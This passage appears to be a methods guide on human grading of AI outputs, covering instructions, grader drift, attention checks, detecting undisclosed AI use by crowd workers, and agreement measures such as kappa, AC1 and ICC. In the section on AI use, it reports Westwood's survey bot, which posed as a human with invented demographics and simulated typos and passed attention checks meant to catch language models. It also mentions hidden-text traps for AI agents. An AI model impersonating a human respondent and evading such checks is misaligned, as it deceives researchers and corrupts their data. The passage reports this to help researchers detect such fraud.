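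Even with enough time, graders cannot judge everything. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), in which people marked errors in texts written from data tables and similar sources, gave graders a separate label for claims they could not check. In *METC* (2026), a study of software that classifies grammar corrections, professional graders marked 309 of 1,600 English assignments as impossible to grade, but only 11 of 400 German ones. When the rate is as high as it was for English, the evaluator should find out whether the outputs or the instructions are at fault.

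If graders can't mark an item as impossible to assess, they have to invent a grade. The conversation quality scale in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which is written for an automated grader, prescribes a score of 4 out of 5 when a conversation is too short to assess. If six of ten conversations were too short and the other four averaged 2, the reported mean would be 3.2, and most of it would come from the six that were too short. Without those six, the mean would be 2, and the report could state how many were left out.

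### Writing the instructions

Many published studies include little detail about what graders were told. Only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed provided guidelines for the human evaluation. Without these guidelines, a reader can't tell whether "accuracy" covered omissions, misleading wording or only plain falsehoods.

The first draft of the instructions should define each grade and give examples, called anchors, of answers that deserve it. The most useful anchors are close to a boundary between grades, because graders rarely need help with excellent or terrible answers. For the ice question, the instructions might define a false statement as one that would lead a child to answer a later question wrongly. "All liquids do this" would count as false under that definition, but "The molecules need more room" would not, even though a physicist might object to the word "need".

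Contrastive ESA defines its scores by how much work a translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, 65 to 80 light proofreading, 45 to 60 substantial revision, 25 to 40 a major rewrite, and 20 or less a new translation. An editor can picture these jobs, so these definitions are easier to apply than words such as "good" and "fair".

To test the new instructions separately from the side-by-side display, Zouhar and colleagues had graders judge one translation at a time with either the old or the new version. With the new version, the average difference between two graders' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Graders also found more errors, 3.5 per passage instead of 2.8, but needed 167 seconds instead of 151. The new version combined clearer definitions, a tutorial and a colour-coded scale in steps of five points, so it is unclear which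 of these helped. System rankings were about equally stable with both versions. Better instructions may therefore matter more for judging individual outputs than for ranking systems over many passages.

### Pilots, training and drift

People who write grading instructions are bad at spotting gaps in them because they know what they meant. In a pilot, two graders independently use the draft instructions to grade the same small set of outputs. They then decide whether each disagreement arose because one of them overlooked something, the instructions were unclear, or the output can reasonably be judged either way. Only unclear instructions call for a new rule. The evaluator revises the instructions and repeats the pilot with new outputs until revisions no longer improve agreement.

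Mei and colleagues graded research papers on how fully each one described its human evaluation. Two of them independently applied a draft list of questions, called a codebook, to five papers per round. After each of four rounds, they discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. The final version had 37 questions.

Three students then joined the two lead authors, and everyone went through three weeks of training:

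1. The team met to go through the codebook.
2. Each person graded the same ten papers independently.
3. The lead authors compared the results with their own and discussed the differences with each person. They also clarified definitions that had proved ambiguous.
4. Everyone graded five more papers independently.

After agreement reached 73%, each grader received separate batches of papers every week. A lead author later checked a random 105 of the papers that others had graded, or 60%.

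The final test rightly used papers that had played no part in the earlier discussions. The procedure's main weakness is that this test covered only five papers. Each person gave 155 answers, but answers about the same paper are related, and one confusing paper could move the result by several points. The team also made the task easier by giving credit for any information on a topic, however incomplete. That was sensible for a survey of reporting habits, but it means the results can't show whether the descriptions were good enough to repeat a study.

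Graders need to be tested on new items because they can agree on the old ones without having learned a general rule. Suppose two graders agree on 21 of 30 pilot answers, or 70%. Six of the nine disagreements have causes that will recur, such as whether a simplification counts as false, and the other three are each specific to one answer. The evaluator writes a rule for each of the nine, and the graders then agree on all 30. On 30 new answers, the rules settle the recurring problems, but about three answers raise new ones, so the graders agree on about 27, or 90%, rather than the 100% they reached on answers they remembered. The 95% interval for that 90% is about 74% to 98%, so a larger test is worthwhile before an expensive study.

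If agreement stays low on new items, adding more rules may not help. The criterion may combine two questions that graders need to answer separately, or graders may genuinely disagree, in which case the evaluator should report the disagreement. For example, rules that force graders to agree on whether a joke is funny would replace their judgements with the evaluator's.

Graders' standards can also change during the work, which is called drift. They get tired, become used to a common fault, or settle into private rules for cases the instructions don't cover. If they grade model A in the first week and model B in the fourth, a drift of 0.4 points towards leniency looks like an advantage for model B. Mixing the outputs of all models in every batch prevents this error but does not stop the drift.

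To detect drift, the evaluator can put some early outputs back into later batches without marking them as repeats. Suppose a grader gives 20 of these outputs a mean score of 3.1 the first time and 3.5 the second, and the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% interval for the mean change is about 0.03 to 0.77, so 20 repeats are just enough to detect a fairly large drift. The evaluator can detect a smaller drift by combining repeats from several graders, if the graders are all drifting in the same direction.

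In the 2025 translation task, Kocmi and colleagues had all ESA graders for a language complete the same task, so it is possible to estimate how harsh or lenient each grader is. Each grader did it only once, so the results can't be used to check whether their standards changed. Placing half of such a task at the beginning of the work and half at the end would give some evidence of both harshness and changes in standards, provided the halves are similar in difficulty.

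Spot checks are another safeguard. They work better when the checker grades the output before seeing the original grade and then compares the two, because a checker who sees the original grade first may simply accept it. When a check reveals drift, the evaluator should retrain the graders and have them regrade the affected outputs. If the evaluator changes the rules midway, the outputs graded earlier need new grades too. Otherwise, the data will contain grades for two different tasks.

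## Detecting careless work and undisclosed AI use

Good instructions and training don't guarantee good data. Suppose a grader passes an explanation of why ice floats even though it contains an obvious falsehood. The grader may have skimmed it, thought the task was to judge style, lied about having a chemistry degree, or pasted the explanation into a chatbot and entered its verdict. A researcher can't tell the cause from that one grade, but the rest of the grader's data will usually differ depending on the cause.

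| Problem | How it tends to show | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Scattered mistakes, even on very easy items, and very short times | Shorter sessions, breaks, check items |
| Misunderstanding | The same kind of mistake again and again, at a normal pace | A quiz on the instructions, then a second explanation |
| Deliberate cheating | High scores only on items that a web search can answer, or several accounts with related internet addresses | Private items, identity checks, supervision |
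| Handing the task to a language model | Answers close to a model's own, pasted or unusually polished text | Clear rules on AI, logs of copying and pasting, supervision |

People who click at random make a human baseline too low, while people who secretly use a strong model make it too high.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a survey of Romanian adults about AI in facial surgery, excludes participants for inattention only if they fail both attention checks. Participants who misunderstand a scenario see it again and get a second try. The protocol excludes them for misunderstanding only if they fail both tries on at least two of the four scenarios.

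Explaining the task again won't help every worker. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and answered surveys for money.

### Setting a cut-off for check items

A check item has a known right answer and is mixed in, unmarked, with the real items. It should be so easy that anyone who reads it will get it right, because a hard one would also test people's ability. For graders of the ice question, a check item could be an explanation that says ice sinks.

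Suppose a test contains eight check items with two options each. Someone who answers each correctly with probability $p$ gets at least $k$ right with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{8}\binom{8}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{8-j}$$

For a random clicker, $p$ is 0.5. For a careful participant who slips 5% of the time, it is 0.95.

| Correct answers required | Random clicker passes | Careful participant passes |
|---|---|---|
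| All 8 | 0.4% | 66.3% |
| At least 7 | 3.5% | 94.3% |
| At least 6 | 14.5% | 99.4% |
| At least 5 | 36.3% | 99.96% |

Suppose 20 of 200 participants click at random and score 50% on the real items, while the other 180 are careful and score 80%. The human baseline is 77% if everyone counts. Requiring six correct answers out of eight removes about 17 clickers and one careful participant, which raises the baseline to 79.5%. Requiring seven removes 19 clickers and 10 careful participants, for a baseline of 79.9%. Requiring all eight removes about 61 careful participants and barely changes the baseline.

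Six correct answers is a sensible cut-off here. Adding options to the check items works better than raising the cut-off. With four options per item, a random clicker gets at least six right only 0.4% of the time, and a careful participant still passes 99.4% of the time.

In *HumanVQA*, 84 of the 100 online participants passed all eight attention checks, 11 failed one, and 5 failed two. Requiring a perfect score would have removed 16 people, most of whom were probably paying attention.

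### Times, repeated items and patterns

Very short response times are good evidence of carelessness. *HumanVQA* excluded one participant whose median response time was 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.8 to 8.6 seconds for everyone else in that part of the study. The participant scored 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Most cases are less clear, so evaluators need a rule, such as a minimum completion time. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a survey experiment, excluded anyone who finished in under 180 seconds, less than a third of the median time. For grading, evaluators can calculate the minimum from the length of the answer. Reading 300 words at 250 words a minute takes 72 seconds, so a grader who takes 10 seconds has not read the whole answer.

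Repeated items catch random clicking, because a person who picks grades at random on a five-point scale gives the same output the same grade only 20% of the time. But someone who gives every output a 4 passes this check. The evaluator can catch that person by looking for long runs of one grade that continue through outputs with obvious faults. A run of 4s alone proves little, because the outputs may all deserve a 4.

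### How common AI use is

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed the usual checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) showed how poorly these checks work against a language model. He built a program around OpenAI's o4-mini that completes surveys without human help. It adopts an invented age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17.

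Westwood's experiment shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Early estimates of AI use were high. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise text. In 2024, 34% of a sample on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Both figures are for writing tasks, where chatbots save the most effort.

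*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI use in their data. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion (28 researchers each). Only five used automatic detectors. The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure what share of answers involved AI. It may be too high, because researchers who had seen the problem were more likely to respond, or too low, because others may not have noticed it.

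*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, the average worker had made about 1,750. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It could be lower, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

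Other recent studies compare recruitment platforms:

- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in mid-2025. They suspected people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete surveys by themselves. They used five tests, including typing patterns and instructions in invisible text that only a program would read.
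- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study by Gordon and colleagues, who used a detection tool made by Prolific.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Participants suspected of using AI | 84% | 8% on Prolific |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one test | 41% | 6% on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms |
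| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as possibly from a chatbot | 16% | Under 1% across 12 suppliers |

Mechanical Turk did worst in all three studies, though its figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's 6% failure rate was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% rate among people who took the same survey in person.

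Prolific has a stake in this debate. It funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not released its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks, but one member of Rothschild's team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also found little AI use on Prolific.

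### Preventing and recording AI use

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin suspected four of 50 Prolific participants of using AI without this request and none of 50 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, note that up to 24% of workers in a study by Veselovsky and colleagues used AI even after being asked not to.

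Asking for answers without AI may work better with some AI agents than with people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but never when asked to answer without AI, and Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7. Agents that completed a survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI if asked. By contrast, every Prolific participant denied using AI, including the five Xu and Malkin suspected of using it.

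Disabling copy and paste can make answers worse and may not stop AI use. When Xu and Malkin disabled it in a survey on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the answers to open questions were useless, such as "yes" or something unrelated. At least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's tracking code. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend allowing participants to paste and recording when they do.

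Completion time is a less reliable sign of AI use than many researchers assume. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may also have had little to do with AI, since 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk and almost everyone else was on Prolific. The difference in platform could also explain why suspects did worse on a reading comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91%).

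Screen recording, which METR uses in its timing studies, gives stronger evidence but intrudes on privacy. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the most secure option, but each session takes a researcher's time. A compromise is to supervise a random fifth of participants. If the unsupervised participants score much higher on the same items, some of them probably had help, though being watched can also lower people's scores.

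### When the answer is a single click

Most research on detecting AI use concerns written answers, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended ones, but graders often just choose a number. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers in a restricted format, so graders may well use AI too.

Grades show few of the usual signs of AI use. A "4" has no writing style, and a grader who copies an output into a chatbot and then clicks on 4 never pastes anything into the grading form. The log would record only that the grader copied text and left the page, which people also do to look up a word. Evaluators have more to examine if they ask for a written reason, but a chatbot can write that too.

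Undetected copying is especially harmful when the evaluator is measuring how well an automated grader agrees with people. Suppose independent human grades match the automated ones 75% of the time. If a fifth of the human grades secretly come from the same model and always match, the measured agreement rises to 80%.

### Scoring workers without an answer key

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting choices copied from an LLM by comparing workers' answers with each other's. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a worker for agreeing with others more often on the same item than across different items. A worker who gives every item a passing grade agrees with others equally often in both cases and so earns no reward.

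Ordinary peer prediction fails if several workers copy the same model, because their answers also match on the same items. The new method removes the agreement that comes from the model. For pass/fail grades, it works like this:

1. The evaluator has a language model grade the outputs.
2. The evaluator puts the outputs the model passed in one group and those it failed in another.
3. Within each group, the evaluator calculates how often a worker agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on the same output, and subtracts how often the worker's grade for one output matches a colleague's grade for another.
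4. The worker's score is the average of the two results, weighted by the size of the groups.

For example, careful graders might pass 70% of the outputs that the model passed, and two of them might agree on the same output 80% of the time. Their verdicts on different outputs would match $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so each would score $0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22$. A grader who copies the model passes every output in this group, so they would agree with a careful grader 70% of the time on both the same output and different outputs, and score 0.

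The method needs several people to grade each output, and it assumes that the outputs are similar to each other. It also assumes that, after accounting for the model's grades, careful graders agree with each other more than copiers agree with careful graders or with other copiers. In tests on two sets of subjective judgements, this second assumption generally held when the evaluator and the copiers used the same model, but it could fail when they used different ones.

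Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On a set of preferences between chatbot answers, the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older methods. Its advantage was only 1 or 2 percentage points for labeling comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The older methods often did better when none of the cheaters used a language model.

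Some real workers scored below the average cheater. They may have been careless or had harder items, but the method also penalises a competent grader who notices a fault that everyone else misses. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's work rather than proof of cheating. The method also can't reliably catch someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. If the model is always right, careful graders give the same grades as the model and everyone scores 0, so the method can't tell careful graders from cheaters. It is best suited to tasks on which people still see things that models miss.

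### False accusations, pay and exclusion rules

When AI use is rare, even a good test flags more unassisted submissions than AI-assisted ones. Suppose a test catches every AI-assisted submission and wrongly flags 2.4% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are AI-assisted, the test flags those 10 and about 24 others. If 400 are AI-assisted, it flags those 400 and about 14 others.

Several weak signs from the same person are better evidence than one. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of AI-assisted submissions. An evaluator who employs the same graders for months may therefore identify the few who use AI repeatedly.

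Refusing to pay someone requires much stronger evidence than leaving their answers out of the analysis. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use, 17 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment. A rejection can also disqualify a worker from future jobs. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections in 100 submissions would exclude someone. They paid everyone who took part, whether or not they suspected them of using AI.

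Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and a chat history showing that the study banned AI. Workers therefore risk little by breaking such a ban. An evaluator who doubts a submission can pay for it and then not invite the worker back.

The evaluator needs to fix the exclusion rules before seeing the results, because an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can determine whether a model beats the human baseline. In the example with 20 random clickers, the baseline was 77% with everyone included and 79.5% after exclusions, so a model that scores 78% beats it only if everyone is included. Excluding people for low scores on the real items is worse, because it inflates the baseline in the same way as screening on the measured skill.

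The exclusion rules should state the cut-off for check items, the minimum time, what counts as evidence of AI use, and who decides unclear cases. That person should not see the participants' scores. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting the filtering procedure, which many papers omit, and comparing the results with and without the excluded answers.

### When AI assistance is legitimate

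Velutharambath and colleagues received answers from 120 researchers on when AI use is acceptable in crowdsourcing. Only 14 said never, and about half accepted it in some situations, such as correcting grammar or working on factual tasks.

Participants in a human baseline should have AI assistance, like calculators and spreadsheets, only if the baseline represents people working with their usual tools. If accountants score 60% alone and 80% with their usual AI assistant, a new model that scores 75% alone beats accountants working without AI but would not improve on current practice. An evaluator who can afford it should randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and report both scores, along with the assistant's name and version.

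Graders can reasonably use AI to translate a word or tidy up a written explanation of their grade. Letting them ask a model for its verdict is riskier because they may adopt it, and their grades would then no longer be an independent check on an automated grader. The instructions should give examples of permitted and forbidden uses, since "do not use AI" leaves graders unsure whether they may use spellcheckers or read the summaries in search results.

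## Measuring whether graders agree

Even careful graders who work without AI sometimes give the same answer different grades. To find out how often, an evaluator has two or more people grade the same answers without seeing each other's grades. Of the papers with more than one grader that Mei and colleagues reviewed, only 51% reported any measure of agreement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban chose papers to cover the main ways of getting this wrong, so the share of papers without such a figure may be lower in the field as a whole.

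### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two graders, Ann and Ben, each pass or fail the same 100 explanations of why ice floats.

| | Ben passes | Ben fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann passes | 45 | 5 |
| Ann fails | 5 | 45 |

Two graders gave the same grade to 90 of 100 answers, so their percent agreement is 90%. Some of that agreement is luck. Each grader passed half of the answers, and two people who each passed half at random would agree on about 50.

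Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this level:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate $P_e$, the evaluator multiplies the two graders' pass rates, multiplies their fail rates, and adds the two products. For Ann and Ben this gives 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

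Ann and Ben then grade 100 answers from a stronger model. They both pass 88 and both fail 2, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They still agree on 90%, but each now passes 93%, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Pass grades that the other grader matched | 90% | 95% |
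| Fail grades that the other grader matched | 90% | 29% |

Ann and Ben could have been equally careful both times and still got a lower kappa the second time. Suppose each of them independently misjudges 5.3% of the good answers and 5.3% of the bad ones. If half of the answers should fail, the expected counts match those for the weaker model, and kappa is 0.80. If only about 2% should fail, the expected counts match those for the stronger model, and kappa is 0.23.

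Ann's fails are much less reliable for the stronger model. She fails 50 answers from the weaker model, and about 47 of them deserve it. She fails only 7 from the stronger model, and about 5 of those are good answers. This is a serious problem for an evaluator looking for rare dangerous answers. It matters much less for comparing two models' pass rates, because errors of this size would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points to about 9.

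Kappa can be zero when graders agree almost perfectly. In *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, people classified personal stories twice. Their two sets of answers about whether the narrator had a visual difficulty matched 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one set of grades contains a single category and the other contains more than one. If every grade in both sets is the same, kappa is undefined.

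### The dispute over rare grades

Critics of kappa object that it estimates chance agreement as if graders guessed every grade at their usual rates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two graders may pass most answers because they correctly recognise that most are good, yet kappa treats this agreement as chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, but kappa's estimate can approach 100%.

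Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two possible grades, that term is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of all grades that are passes. For the weaker model, chance agreement is again 50% and AC1 is 0.80. For the stronger model, chance agreement is 13% and AC1 is 0.89.

AC1 can be misleading in the other direction, by being too high. If Ann and Ben each passed a random 93% of answers without reading them, they would agree on about 87%. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.85. If they both passed 90 of 100 answers and disagreed on the other 10, they would never agree that an answer failed, but their AC1 would still be 0.89. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found that AC1 stays very close to percent agreement when graders agree only on the common grade.

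According to *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), almost all experts consider percent agreement the most flawed measure, but they disagree about how to estimate chance agreement.

Evaluators can publish all four counts from the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. They should also report agreement on passes and fails separately, since the 29% agreement on fails shows the problem more clearly than either kappa or AC1. If failures are rare but important, both graders can judge an extra set of answers that are likely to fail. The kappa for that set will probably be higher, so evaluators should report it separately.

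### Measures for other kinds of grades

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who both grade every answer using unordered categories, such as types of error. Other designs need other measures.

| Design | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two graders, ordered grades such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more grades per answer, always the same number, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more graders with ordered grades, or any design with missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha |
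| Numerical scores, such as 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation |

**Weighted kappa** counts large disagreements between graders more heavily than small ones, whereas ordinary kappa counts them all equally. A four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. Caban gives the example of AgentProcessBench, which graded on a three-step scale and reported 89.1% agreement and an ordinary kappa of 0.767. Those figures don't show whether graders who disagreed were one step apart or two.

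The choice of weights can change weighted kappa a great deal. Suppose Ann uses the grades 1 to 4 equally often and Ben always gives one point more. They never agree exactly, and their ordinary kappa is −0.23. Their weighted kappa is 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic ones. The correlation between their grades is 1, because correlation ignores constant differences in leniency.

**Fleiss' kappa** averages agreement over all pairs of graders, who need not be the same people for every answer. Suppose three graders agree unanimously on 80 of 100 answers and split two to one on the other 20. In a split, one of the three pairs agrees, so average pairwise agreement is about 87%. If 60% of all grades are passes, chance agreement is 52% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.72. A paper could report either 80% or 87% as "percent agreement", so it needs to define the term.

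**Krippendorff's alpha** is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It has versions for unordered, ordered and numerical grades, and it works when some grades are missing, for example because graders were allowed to skip disturbing items. For two graders, unordered categories and no missing grades, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because kappa uses each grader's own pass rate while alpha pools all the grades. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case.

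**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. It has several versions, and a paper should name the one it used:

- Consistency versions ignore constant differences in leniency, while absolute-agreement versions count them as disagreement. For Ann's and Ben's grades above, the ICC is 1.00 for consistency and 0.71 for absolute agreement. Consistency is enough if the same graders judge every model, but not if different graders judge different models.
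- Single-grader versions describe one person's scores, while average versions describe the mean of several people's scores. A single-grader ICC of 0.50 corresponds to 0.75 for the mean of three graders.

The ICC also depends on how much the outputs' true scores differ. If the true scores of a mixed set of outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points and the grading errors have a standard deviation of 5, the ICC is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. If the same graders make errors of the same size but judge only strong outputs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the ICC falls to 0.50. Kappa has a similar problem when some grades are rare.

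Exam marking provides examples of both effects. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 291 criteria five times each. The ICCs between runs were 0.79 to 0.87, although 50% to 64% of the marks changed at least once. Most of the changes were small compared with the differences between marks for different criteria and answers. On a fisheries question, the weighted kappa between the best single model and the examiner was only 0.27, even though the model's marks were off by an average of 0.12. Students had scored 92% of the available marks on that question, so their marks probably varied little.

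Tonmoy and colleagues also had two other teachers mark the same work, without seeing the examiner's marks or each other's. The average weighted kappa between the three people was 0.55. The two teachers gave exactly the same mark on only 19.6% of criteria, but exact matches were unlikely because they could choose any multiple of 0.05. The average gap between two people's marks, which is often easier to interpret than the coefficients, was about 0.7 on criteria worth at most 4.

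### The trouble with labels such as "substantial"

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

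By these labels, Ann and Ben's agreement was "substantial" for the weaker model and only "fair" for the stronger one, although they could have been equally accurate both times. The labels also don't show how uncertain each kappa is. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.80 is about 0.68 to 0.92, which spans two labels. The interval for 0.23 is about −0.09 to 0.56, which runs from worse than chance to "moderate".

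The labels mean even less when applied to other measures. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, the same psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values of the two measures are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels should not be used for AC1.

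*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes an alpha of 0.81 and an ICC of 0.84 as "almost perfect". The grading may well have been careful, but this is the consistency version of the ICC, which would be just as high if one grader always gave a point more than the others.

Caban calls the use of Landis and Koch's scale for automated graders a "category error" and proposes thresholds that depend on the stakes. Alpha would have to reach 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety, bias, fairness and risk scores, and 0.80 for results that decide whether a system is deployed. Stricter thresholds for higher stakes make sense, but any fixed threshold has the same problem with rare grades. Ann and Ben would meet the 0.80 threshold for one model and miss even the 0.67 threshold for the other.

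A better approach is to work out how much error a given level of agreement implies. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of systematic and random error to 300 time measurements, averaged over three experts. The simulation showed which errors produced which agreement values.

The 5.3% error rate for Ann and Ben comes from a simple version of this approach. At that rate, they would pass 93% of the stronger model's answers when about 98% deserve to pass. That gap may be acceptable for a rough comparison with a much weaker model, but not for a claim that 7% of the answers are bad.

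### Correcting GDPval's agreement for chance

In GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Agreement is therefore 0 if the graders have opposite preferences and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. By this measure, human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

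These figures don't allow for chance. Suppose that 40% of grades are wins for the model, 15% are ties and 45% are losses, and that two graders choose at random at these rates. The expected difference between their scores is

$$2(0.40)(0.45)(1) + 2(0.40)(0.15)(0.5) + 2(0.15)(0.45)(0.5) \approx 0.49$$

so chance agreement is about 51%. Corrected in the same way as kappa, agreement between the experts is (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40. Agreement between the automated grader and the experts is about 0.30, if the automated grader gives wins, ties and losses at the same rates.

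Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader's agreement with experts as only 5% below the experts' agreement with each other. After correcting for chance agreement, the grader's score is about three-quarters of the experts'. Whether that is good enough to replace people depends on what kinds of mistakes the grader makes.

The assumed shares somewhat overstate the models' performance. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6% of the time, compared with 55% in the example. The published win rates for OpenAI's models, not counting ties, range from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. With 30% wins, 10% ties and 60% losses, which is probably closer to the average, chance agreement rises to 55%. Agreement corrected for chance is then about 0.35 for the experts and 0.24 for the automated grader.

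Chance agreement also varies between models. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. If GPT-4o tied 5% of the time, two graders choosing at random would agree about 75% of the time, because nearly all of their grades would be losses. An agreement of 80% would then be only 0.21 after correcting for chance. It is therefore best to make this correction separately for each model.

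Patwardhan and colleagues say that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the grades are ordered. This is a fair objection to the two kappas in their basic forms, which treat a win and a tie as no closer than a win and a loss. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered grades, and Caban recommends it for designs of this kind. The correction above is itself a linearly weighted kappa that assumes both graders give wins, ties and losses at the same rates.

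With a corrected agreement of 0.35 to 0.40, one expert's verdict on a single piece of work is weak evidence of what another expert would prefer. The experts weren't necessarily careless, since two competent professionals can weigh accuracy and style differently.

### Finding out why graders disagree

An evaluator can't tell from an overall agreement figure what to fix. Suppose Carla joins Ann and Ben as a grader, and the three use four criteria to judge 50 explanations of why ice floats. They agree 83% of the time on average. Calculating agreement separately for each criterion shows where they disagree.

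| Criterion | Average agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than water | 96% |
| Explains that water expands as it freezes | 92% |
| Contains nothing false | 71% |
| Uses words a twelve-year-old knows | 72% |

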